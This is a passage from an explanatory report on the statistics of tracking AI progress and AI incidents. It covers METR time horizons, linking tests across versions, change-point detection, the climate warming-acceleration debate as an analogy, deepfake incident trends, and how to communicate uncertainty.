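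METR needed harder tasks because the best models could already do most of the old ones. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old set had around 230 tasks, few of them long and none over 30 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the available tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. In May, METR added a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

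The choice of curve also matters more near the top of the test. In March, METR (2026) tried several reasonable alternatives, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 35%. In one check, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length.

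METR also checked whether leaked tasks might have inflated the results. About 15% of the tasks were public, so a developer could have trained on them, even by accident. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by no more than 5–10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a group of AI research tasks, all of them public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at AI research in other tests. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. A fairer check for leaks would compare public and private tasks of the same type.

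The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR had overestimated every task length by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change.

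An error that differs between short and long tasks wouldn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger professionals had timed the harder tasks. If they had, the times recorded for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

Doubling the horizon also doesn't always require the same improvement in a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's older tasks. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, length made almost no difference. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

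The UK AI Security Institute's cyber series passed through the same range between 2023 and 2025. If its cyber tasks resemble METR's software tasks in this respect, some of the eight-month doubling needed little extra ability. Checking this requires task-level results, which the Institute could analyse without publishing the tasks.

The Institute's doubling time of eight months and METR's of 3.6 months come from different tasks, models and periods, and only the Institute's is about hacking. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that progress became more than twice as fast. A claim that progress sped up has to compare two periods within one series. According to Cotra, METR's own horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

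### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, which makes them tidier than most jobs. The human times come from people new to the task, so an employee who already knows the software would often be faster. METR reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a computer scored it.

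The November update therefore adds open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A doubling time would be hard to define anyway, because a researcher's rating has no natural unit like hours.

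*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure these horizons directly. Naam derived them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Even if that conversion has a large error, it would be unsafe to assume that a horizon of 27 hours means a company could hand over a 27-hour job. The ratios don't show whether METR's growth rate is wrong, because real work could be harder by a constant factor. Naam also reports slower growth inside OpenAI than the extrapolations predict, but only from June to October.

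### Joining an old test to a new one

Every long-running test eventually needs new questions. The OECD has dealt with this since 2000 in PISA, its international test of reading, mathematics and science among 15-year-olds. Each round includes some questions from earlier rounds, and statisticians use pupils' answers to these to place the new results on the old scale. A different set of shared questions would have given a slightly different placement. The OECD calls this uncertainty link error and includes it whenever it compares two rounds:

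**standard error of the change = √(first standard error² + second standard error² + link error²)**

Suppose a country's average rises by 6 points, and each round's average has a standard error of 2. Without link error, the standard error of the change is √(4 + 4), or 2.8, and the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 11.5, so the country seems to have improved. If the link error is 3, the standard error becomes √(4 + 4 + 9), or 4.1, and the interval runs from −2.1 to 14.1, so the data no longer rule out a decline.

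Testing more pupils doesn't reduce link error. If the country tested four times as many, each standard error would fall to about 1, but the interval would still include zero, running from −0.5 to 12.5. Reducing link error requires more shared questions, or ones whose difficulty is more stable. Link error doesn't affect a comparison of two countries in the same round, because both took the same test. Similarly, an AI tester can rank two new models on a new test without a link to the old one, and needs the link only for a claim about change.

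AI testers have an option that school testers lack. Last decade's pupils are no longer 15, but an old model can take a new test. In this invented example, four models take both tests:

| Model | Old test | New test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| B | 58% | 36% | 22 points |
| C | 66% | 47% | 19 points |
| D | 74% | 53% | 21 points |

The new test is harder by 20 points on average. That average has a standard error of 0.9 points and, because it is based on only four models, a 95% interval of about 3 points either way. If a fifth model scores 65% on the new test, the body can estimate that it would have scored about 85% on the old one, plus or minus 3 points from uncertainty in the link between the tests alone. If the four differences had been 10, 30, 14 and 26, their average would still be 20, but the interval would be about 15 points either way. The two tests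 would then probably be measuring different skills, and the body would do better to declare a series break.

Adding a fixed number of points works only in the middle of the scale. The same increase in difficulty lowers scores near 100% by fewer points, so analysts usually work with the odds of success. If the new test divides every model's odds by 2.7, a model that scored 80% on the old test would score about 60% on the new one, and a model that scored 98% would score about 95%. Nguyen and Fithian use a fuller version of this approach, item-response theory, which estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty on a single scale.

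The models that take both tests need to score in the middle range on each. An early model that fails every task on the new test shows only that the test is too hard for it, and the latest model is equally uninformative if it solves everything on the old test. An organization that waits until its old test is too easy for the latest models before writing a new one may find that no model scores in the middle range on both. It should start the new test while the best models still fail a fair share of the old tasks.

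A body that compares results across years should also save models to rerun later. Companies withdraw their older models, but the body can keep a copy of a model if the developer has released its weights, the numbers that define it. A few of these models, from several developers, could serve as a permanent link between old and new tests. They may not be enough on their own, because the difference between two tests can be larger for open models than for the strongest commercial ones.

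Leaked questions can bias the link between an old test and a new one, as well as individual scores. Suppose the models used to link the tests had trained on some of the old questions, which raised their scores on the old test by 5 points. The new test will then look 5 points harder than it is, and every later model's adjusted score will be 5 points too high. The error stays in the series after the old test is retired. Estimating the link from private tasks alone avoids this, if there are enough of them.

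METR still publishes its original series, which includes models released up to November 2025, next to a version with a larger set of tasks. Readers can compare the horizons of models that appear in both. Other bodies should also publish both series whenever they replace a test, and should include the link error in the uncertainty of any growth rate that spans the change.

### Fixed conditions or the best available tools

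A testing body must also decide whether to keep its tools the same for every model or give each model the best ones available. In this invented example, testers run two models with two sets of tools:

| | 2024 tools | 2026 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 30% | 42% |
| 2026 model | 45% | 63% |

If an organization tests each model once, using the best tools available that year, its results rise from 30% to 63%, or 33 points. The rise is 15 points if it tests every model with the 2024 tools, and 21 points if it uses the 2026 tools.

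A security agency deciding how strong its defences must be needs the 63% figure, because attackers will use the best tools they can find. The 33-point rise measures how much the threat from models and tools together has grown. A regulator asking whether a developer's new model is more dangerous than its predecessor needs to compare the two models within one column. The result differs between the columns because the newer model makes better use of the newer tools, so the regulator should see both.

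A fixed set of tools goes out of date and can distort the trend. The UK AI Security Institute compared a simple scaffold with the best outside scaffolds on a public software engineering test. The best scaffolds helped most in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and their advantage has since shown signs of shrinking. If it did shrink, scores with the simple scaffold rose faster than those of the best agents, and a reader who saw only the simple scaffold's scores would overestimate how quickly the best agents were improving. The Institute is unsure of the cause, which may be that the test was running out of difficult tasks.

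"Best available" can mean very different amounts of work. If staff spend two weeks adapting the tools to one model and two days on the next, the second will look worse than it should. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then scores the model on a separate, larger set, so that staff can't fit the tools to the scored tasks. A body could also register in advance how much staff time each model will get.

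A fixed budget also needs a unit. If the price per token halves, a limit of $100 per task buys twice as many tokens, while a limit set in tokens doesn't reflect that attackers can now afford more. Publishing scores at several budgets lets readers compare models at equal computing or equal cost. Running every model under every condition would be expensive, so a body could test all models with one fixed set of tools and budget, and add a best-effort result for the few strongest.

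## Deciding whether and when a trend changed

Even a series that uses the same test or counting rule throughout moves up and down by chance, so a claim that it changed course needs its own test. Three shapes are easy to confuse. In a steady rise, the count grows by the same percentage every month. In a jump in level, it moves to a new height within a month or so and then carries on as before. In a change of slope, it starts to grow faster or slower from some date onward. One equation covers all three:

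**log(expected count) = a + b × time + c × after + d × months since the change**

"After" is 0 before the change-point and 1 from then on, and the number of months since the change is 0 before it. In a steady rise, c and d are both zero. A jump makes c nonzero and a change of slope makes d nonzero, so a claim that a rise sped up is a claim that d is positive. A jump often comes from a single event, such as a product launch or a new search rule at the database, while a steeper slope means that the count will move further from its old path each month.

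### How much evidence a change needs

Suppose a database records an average of 20 incidents a month for 12 months, then 30 a month for the next 12. If nothing had changed, the best estimate would be 25 a month throughout. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how much better two rates fit the data than one. For Poisson counts it is:

**2 × [240 × ln(20 ÷ 25) + 360 × ln(30 ÷ 25)] = 24.2**

The 240 and 360 are the total incidents in each year. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst needs a penalty for the extra complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common choice, adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of observations for each extra quantity. Here there are two, the second rate and the date of the change, so the penalty is 2 × ln(24), or 6.4, and the improvement in fit is well above it.

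The result no longer passes the test if the incidents come in clusters. If the variance is four times the mean, the analyst divides the statistic by four, which gives 6.0, below the threshold.

Autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's deviation to carry over into the next, similarly weakens the evidence. A scandal can produce follow-up stories for months, and an editor may spend a season searching one country's press. If half of each month's deviation carries over, 24 months contain about as much information as 8 independent ones, and the original 24.2 falls to about 8.

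The threshold for significance also depends on how the analyst chose the date. If the analyst named it in advance, perhaps because a law took effect that month, a statistic above 3.8 is significant at the 5% level. If the analyst tries every date and keeps the one with the highest statistic, that statistic will exceed 3.8 in roughly a third of 24-month series in which nothing changed. Keeping false alarms to 5% then requires a threshold of about 8. The BIC penalty lies between the two thresholds and would accept a false change about one time in ten. The clustered series, with a statistic of 6.0, would therefore be significant if the analyst took the date from the law, but not if the analyst picked it by looking at the graph.

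A 95% interval for the date includes every date whose statistic is within about 7.4 of the best one. If each month in the example equals its average, the interval extends two months on either side of the true date. In the clustered version, the best statistic is only 6.0, so the interval covers the whole series.

Recent changes are the hardest to establish because there are few months of data after them. If the monthly count had been 20 for 22 months and 30 for the last two, the statistic would be 7.8 without clustering and about 2 with it.

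All these tests compare a jump with no change. Steady growth of 3.4% a month would also produce yearly averages of 20 and 30. The analyst also has to fit a steady rise, and should announce a change-point only if a jump fits the data better than both a steady rise and no change.

### Three methods

Segmented log-linear regression, which the National Cancer Institute uses for cancer rates, joins straight lines at dates that the data choose:

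**log(expected count) = log(exposure) + a + b × time + d × max(0, time − break date)**

If b is 0.01 and d is 0.03, the rate grows by 1% a month before the break and 4.1% a month after it. To test whether the break is real, the analyst can fit a single line, shuffle the deviations from it thousands of times, and find the best break in each shuffled series. The break in the original data has to improve the fit more than at least 95% of these do. This test accounts for the search over dates, but shuffling removes any autocorrelation, so the test is too lenient when neighbouring months have similar deviations.

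PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) looks for any number of change-points at once. It finds the split of the series that minimises:

**total misfit within segments + penalty × number of change-points**

Misfit is usually the sum of squared distances between the data points and their segment's average. For each month in turn, the algorithm finds the way of dividing the series up to that month that gives the lowest total of misfit and penalties, and it discards earlier dates that can no longer be part of the best division. This makes it fast enough for very long series. The penalty determines how many changes it reports, since an extra change-point has to reduce the misfit by more than the penalty.

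In this form, PELT fits only flat segments, so it represents a steady rise as a series of steps. If a count climbs by exactly one a month from 13 to 36, and the analyst scales the misfit by the Poisson variance and uses a penalty of 6.4, PELT will report at least one jump where there is none.

The third method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, watches a series as it arrives. Suppose the normal level is 20 incidents a month and the monitoring body wants to catch a rise to 30. It keeps a running total:

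**new total = max(0, old total + this month's count − 25)**

The rule subtracts 25 from each month's count, adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 10. Monthly counts of 22, 31, 28 and 33 give totals of 0, 6, 9 and 17, so the alarm comes in the fourth month. With Poisson counts, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 25 years and detects a real rise to 30 a month in about three months. If the variance is four times the mean, false alarms come about once a year, and the reporting body has to raise the threshold and accept slower detection.

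| | Segmented regression | PELT | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Counts, exposure and the largest number of breaks allowed | The series, a measure of misfit and a penalty | Each new count, the normal level, the rise worth catching and a threshold |
| Outputs | Break dates and growth rates, with intervals | The number and dates of breaks, without intervals | An alarm and a rough starting date |
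| Main assumptions | Connected straight lines on a log scale; independent errors unless modelled | Flat segments; independent observations | A known, stable normal level; independent counts |
| Typical failure | Puts the break at the wrong date when the series jumps | Splits a slope into steps | Mistakes slow growth in use or reporting for a new hazard |

If monthly tests are independent, a body that skips these methods and tests each month's new data at the 5% level has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing each month at about 0.4% (0.05 ÷ 12) lowers the yearly chance to about 5%. If each test instead reuses all the data so far, the tests overlap, so the yearly chance at the 5% level is nearer 20%, and a monthly level of about 1% is enough to lower it to 5%.

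A body that monitors indefinitely could keep its total chance of a false alarm below 5% by allowing a 2.5% chance in the first year and halving it every year after. But its tests would become less sensitive each year. CUSUM avoids this by controlling the average time between false alarms instead. It will eventually give a false alarm, but the body can say in advance how often to expect one.

### How climate scientists argued about a break

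Climate scientists have publicly tested for change-points for years, with better data than AI monitoring has. The dispute began with frequent claims in the 2000s and 2010s that global warming had paused. *On the definition and identifiability of the alleged "hiatus" in global warming* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes, 2015) found that published start dates for the pause spanned a decade. Under each definition, the slow trend was within the normal range for a period of that length. People had seen a flat stretch and then chosen a start date to fit it.

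After 2023 broke temperature records, people debated whether warming had sped up. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) fitted segmented trends to four global temperature series ending in 2023. When they required the lines to connect, they found one change in each series, between 1967 and 1973, and none since. They also found no change in recent decades when they let the lines jump at the break.

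They also showed that ignoring autocorrelation can lead an analyst to find extra breaks in a trend. When they treated each year's deviation as independent, they found additional breaks in one record around 2000 and 2012, the second of them an acceleration. That model was invalid because the deviations were strongly correlated from year to year.

Beaulieu and colleagues left open the possibility that warming had sped up. In the same record, the best candidate for a recent change came after 2012, with warming of 0.019°C a year before it and 0.029°C a year after. That is a 53% increase, but the later rate would have had to reach at least 0.039°C a year to be distinguishable from chance when the date of the change is unknown. A surge that began in 2015 would have had to increase the warming rate by 133% to be detectable in 2024. An increase of about 35% starting around 2010 would become detectable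 only around 2035.

AI monitoring bodies should publish the same calculation, because "we found no change" means little unless readers know how large a change the test could have detected. In the clustered incident example, the second year's average would have to reach about 32 a month, a rise of nearly 60%, to exceed the threshold of 8.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, attacked the noise instead. Three natural influences cause much of the short-term variation in global temperature: El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific; dust from volcanic eruptions; and changes in the Sun's output. They modelled temperature as:

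**temperature = smooth trend + El Niño effect + volcanic effect + solar effect + noise**

They estimated the size and delay of each effect from the data, subtracted all three effects, and tested what was left for a break at an unknown date, using simulated series to set the significance threshold. Like Beaulieu and colleagues, they found no significant change in the unadjusted data, even after adding 2024. In the adjusted data, they found a break in 2013 or 2014 in all five temperature records, with over 99% confidence. The estimated warming rate since then is between 0.34 and 0.42°C a decade, compared with about 0.2°C since the 1970s.

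Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* notes that the two teams used the same statistical method. They disagreed because one had removed the natural variation first.

The second result is less secure than it appears from the 99% figure. When Foster and Rahmstorf left out 2023 and 2024, only two of the five records still reached 95% confidence, and they concede that their adjustments may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on those two years. Reschenhofer (2026), in *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming*, also concludes that warming is accelerating, but urges caution about statistical significance and is unsure how much the adjustments help. According to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*, Robert Lund, a statistician who worked on the 2024 paper, was still less sure of an acceleration than of the warming itself.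 A commentary on RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, reports only "some evidence for acceleration".

Subtracting the effects first can also make the result look too certain if the test then treats the adjustment as exact. Other researchers estimate the effects and the trend in one step. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) includes El Niño and sunspots in the same regression as the trend, and *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) estimates a flexible warming path and the outside influences together.

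A statistically significant result also does not establish the shape of the change. Foster and Rahmstorf used two models to reject steady warming, one with a smooth curve and one with a sudden bend. The curve gives a current rate of 0.25 to 0.29°C a decade and the bend gives 0.34 to 0.42°C, and they point out that these cannot both be right. A moving ten-year trend agreed better with the bend.

Breaking a series into smaller parts can also hide a change. *Space-time signatures of surface warming accelerations since 1970* found a detectable change in the warming rate in only 4–10% of the areas it tested, depending on the dataset. Local temperatures vary more than the global average, and counts for one type of AI incident in one country are likewise noisier than the total.

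AI monitoring has no close equivalent of the climate adjustments. Scientists measure volcanic dust and sunspots separately from surface temperature, and global temperature does not cause either. The El Niño index is less independent, since it uses ocean temperatures that are part of the global average. Public attention to AI is much less independent than that, because AI harm drives it.

### The deepfake break of March 2022

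*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* made this kind of adjustment before looking for a break. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. They predicted each month's count from the GitHub stars of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curved time trend. They compared the actual counts with the predictions on a log scale and ran PELT on the result.

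| Period | Incidents a month | Adjusted level, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – February 2022 | 0.3 | −0.83 |
| March 2022 – September 2025 | 6.5 | +0.43 |

They describe the first two periods as dormant and the break in March 2022 as an irreversible move to a higher level of risk. They also argue that this move is visible in the adjusted series about a year earlier than in the raw counts.

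The first 60 months contain only about 14 incidents, so most months had none. The number of incidents hardly changed in July 2020, but the adjusted level fell by 0.78 standard deviations because the prediction had risen.

The prediction also includes an accelerating trend, so the adjusted series shows where incident counts departed from a smooth curve, not how high the risk was. If the curve has the wrong shape, the counts will be above it for one long stretch and below it for another, and PELT will report a jump between the two.

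The analysts had to choose how much clustering the regression should allow for, and their choice made breaks easier to find. A value of 0.5 fitted the data best, but they used 1.5, partly because values below 1 left the adjusted series too smooth for PELT. They report that the basic finding also holds at 0.5. Even so, an analyst who picks a setting because it leaves breaks to detect needs to apply a stricter test afterwards.

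Their sensitivity checks support a change of some kind but not the date:

| Setting | Break or breaks where the adjusted level rises |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, with PELT penalties from 3.0 to 7.5 | March 2022 |
| Lowest penalty that gives five segments (1.0) | October 2021 and January 2023 |
| Older GitHub stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Older GitHub stars lose half their weight in 24 months | September 2021 |

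The last row is puzzling because it uses the same 24-month setting and penalty as the main analysis, yet it gives four segments instead of three and a break six months earlier. Abraham and colleagues count every row as confirmation, since each shows a low period followed by a high one. That is fair for the direction of the change, but the candidate dates span 16 months, and that range does not include chance error, for which PELT gives no interval.

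The claim that the change is "irreversible" also depends on the penalty. With five segments, the adjusted level returns almost to its average in February 2025, even though recorded incidents then reached their highest rate, 13.2 a month, because GitHub stars had grown even faster. That last segment lasts only eight months, and the correction for late reports raises the counts in up to half of those months, so it does not establish a recovery either.

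The paper attributes the March 2022 break to "the mainstream release of high-fidelity generative tools", naming Roop and FaceFusion, but Roop appeared on GitHub in May 2023 and FaceFusion in August 2023, 14 and 17 months after the break. The paper's appendix also describes Roop as the tool that triggered a viral explosion in 2023. Both tools came out too late to explain even the January 2023 break. So many AI tools are coming out that an analyst could find one near almost any date, so even a matching release date would have been weak evidence that a tool caused the break.

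Climate scientists separate detection, which is showing that something changed, from attribution, which is showing why. Attribution normally comes only after detection, and it needs evidence beyond a coincidence of dates, such as reports that name the tool involved.

Short segments also affect the paper's tests of policy. The paper credits an August 2020 update to TikTok's rules with a significant fall in risk, based on a comparison of the three months before and the three months after. At 0.3 incidents a month, those six months would contain about two incidents, so a single case could have reversed the result.

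The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that the database recorded far more deepfake incidents from 2023 onward and that the increase was larger than interest in eight software tools and Google searches would predict. The raw counts alone are enough to show the increase, since about ten incidents date from the 15 months to December 2022 and nearly 170 from the 25 months after that.

### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

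The same questions apply to change-points in test results. Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score nearly doubled in April 2024.

The analysis started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 possible break dates, and chose the one that fit best, 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it.

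Epoch AI compared the two-line fit with a single straight line. With the break date counted as an extra parameter, the BIC (lower is better) was 47.0 for the two lines and 50.4 for the single line, which is moderate support for a break. When the team resampled the models 2,000 times, the two lines had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. An acceleration is therefore likely, but its date is much too uncertain for a headline to give it as "April 2024".

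The report links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, after the 90% interval for the break had ended. Unlike in the deepfake case, the method plausibly explains this mismatch. In Epoch AI's later data, the best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 with o1-mini in September, about as much as the previous trend would have added in a year. Because connected lines cannot jump, the second line has to start climbing before September to come close to both scores, which makes the estimated break earlier.

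A follow-up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested that possibility by fitting eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with a break, several smooth accelerating curves, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions of later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This is a harder test than BIC because a flexible curve that only fits past noise will predict badly.

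Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the index itself, METR's time horizons on a log scale, and a set of mathematics tests. The separate lines fit these three best overall, with a jump in level for reasoning models and growth two to three times as fast. But several smooth curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The data are stronger evidence of faster progress than of a sudden break.

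The fourth measure, built from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and does not let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on such conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier results, too little to detect most breaks. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can use the results to train models, so the finding may not extend to other work.

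In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI reports growth of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best non-reasoning models. Staff sorted the models by hand rather than searching for a break date. They counted everything up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and everything later as reasoning. A split based on how models work is easier to defend than one based on the best-fitting date. But Epoch AI adopted this split after seeing the acceleration, so the same scores are not an independent test of it.

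*General capability*, a forum post, objects that the index has no natural unit. Its spacing, like that of IQ scores, depends on modelling assumptions, so a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as a step from 85 to 100. This matters most for a change of slope, because stretching the lower part of the scale could straighten the bend while keeping every model in the same order. A claim that progress sped up should therefore name the scale, and it is stronger when the speed-up also appears on a measure with a natural unit, as it does with METR's hours of human work.

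Epoch AI's update also forecasts that, if the trend for reasoning models continues, the next record-setting model at the end of 2026 has a 90% probability of scoring between about 166 and 176. Analysts can test this forecast on models that did not exist when the trend was fitted, so they don't need to correct for having searched past dates for a change in trend.

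## Stating uncertainty and giving early warnings

When a monitoring body finds a possible rise in AI risk, it has to state how sure it is and decide whether to announce the rise before being certain.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

Suppose a database holds 200 voice-clone frauds for one year and 260 for the next, a rise of 30%. The 95% interval for the growth factor is:

**1.3 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/260)) = 1.08 to 1.56**

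The formula uses only the two counts. It accounts for chance variation but assumes that every record is correct, that the database recorded the same share of frauds in both years, and that no more reports will arrive. In the table, each range for growth in the true number of frauds accounts for only one kind of uncertainty.

| Kind of uncertainty | In this example | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | The same underlying rate can produce different counts | 8% to 56% |
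| Measurement error | Between 5% and 15% of each year's records are not voice-clone frauds | 16% to 45% |
| Missing events | The share of frauds that reach the database rose by up to a fifth | 8% to 30% |
| Choice of model | Dating frauds by when they happened gives a different total from dating them by report | 22% or 30% |
| Later revision | Late reports will add 2% to 10% to the second year | 33% to 43% |

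With ten times as many records and the same growth, the first range would narrow to 23–38%, but the others would stay as wide. In a large database, chance may therefore be the smallest of the five problems. The usual interval for test scores omits similar errors, such as the link error between an old test and a new one.

The self-driving incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* show that a narrow interval can be misleading. Counted by the date they happened, incidents rose 44%, with an interval from 11% to 87%. Another appendix reports a 64% fall, apparently left over from the earlier count by report date, with a p-value below 0.001. The paper therefore contains two statistically significant trends in opposite directions.

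### Reporting the range of results

An analyst can show how much such choices matter by running every reasonable combination of them, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. Suppose the body in the fraud example wants the change in frauds per use. Its sources disagree about whether use grew by 10% or 25%, whether reporting stayed the same or improved by 10%, and whether late reports will add nothing or 5% to the second year. That makes eight analyses:

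| | Late reports add nothing | Late reports add 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Use up 10%, reporting unchanged | +18% | +24% |
| Use up 10%, reporting up 10% | +7% | +13% |
| Use up 25%, reporting unchanged | +4% | +9% |
| Use up 25%, reporting up 10% | −5% | −1% |

Only the +24% result has an interval (3% to 49%) that excludes no change. A body that chose its analysis after seeing the table could announce that result and truthfully call it statistically significant. A fair summary would be: "Recorded frauds rose 30%. Frauds per use changed by between −5% and +24%, depending on how we measure use, reporting and delay. One of our eight analyses found a statistically significant change."

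The eight results share the same data, and some of the assumptions may be better than others, so the results should not be treated as independent or equally strong evidence. The body should set the list of analyses in advance, since adding weak ones would widen the range and dropping inconvenient ones would narrow it. It should also identify the choice that affects the results most. Here that is the growth in use, so a better measure of use would help answer the question more than another year of incident reports.

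### Manski's case against certainty

The economist Charles Manski calls the habit of publishing exact figures that the evidence cannot support "incredible certitude". According to the National Academies, his examples include the US growth and poverty rates, which agencies typically publish as single numbers, and ten-year predictions of what new laws will cost.

A single figure for economic growth can hide a lot of uncertainty. In 2018 the UK's Office for National Statistics put growth in gross domestic product (GDP) at 1.5%. Galvão and Mitchell (2022), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, found that revisions to its first estimates over the next four years typically have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. A 95% range for the revised figure would therefore run from about 0% to 3%, or from stagnation to a healthy economy. The Bank of England does publish ranges, which show almost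 as much uncertainty about last quarter's growth as about next quarter's.

Manski divides the uncertainty in official figures into three kinds. Transitory uncertainty shrinks as late data arrive. Permanent uncertainty remains because some data will never arrive, such as the answers of people who refuse a survey. Conceptual uncertainty concerns what the statistic means. AI incident counts have all three because some reports arrive late, some harms are never recorded, and people disagree about what an AI incident is.

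Manski's main argument is that people make poor decisions when they don't know how far a figure could be wrong. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, he complained that experts had acknowledged the pandemic's uncertainties without quantifying them. AI monitoring has much the same problem. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute both publish sensible warnings about their data, but readers can't tell from them whether a reported rise of 50% might really be 40% or zero.

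Statistics offices can reasonably object that an interval based on guesses could be another form of false precision. The ONS, for example, builds GDP from many sources, some with errors of unknown size, and says there is no simple way to measure the accuracy of the total. A body can partly answer this objection by publishing its assumptions with the range, as in the fraud table. Readers who think use grew by 40% can then see that the range doesn't cover their view.

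### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Officials often assume that stating uncertainty lowers public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption in five experiments with 5,780 people in total.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance.

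Pooling the first four experiments gave these changes in trust, measured in standard deviations:

| | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Range added | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement added | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment answered questions. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the 3.9% rate made the figure seem less certain, but had no detectable effect on trust in it or in the statisticians. The results also held for immigration figures, a divisive subject. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less, but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

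Larger studies have mostly agreed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 10,519 people in 12 countries saw an estimate that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for COVID-19. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and describing the uncertainty in words lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal description clearly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study with 2,309 people in the UK, the range did not reduce trust, even when the figure was a forecast. Galvão and Mitchell ran two trials on GDP, with more than 3,000 people in 2018 and more than 4,000 during the pandemic slump of 2020. Numerical ranges brought people's guesses about the size of GDP revisions closer to the historical record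 without lowering trust in the statistics office.

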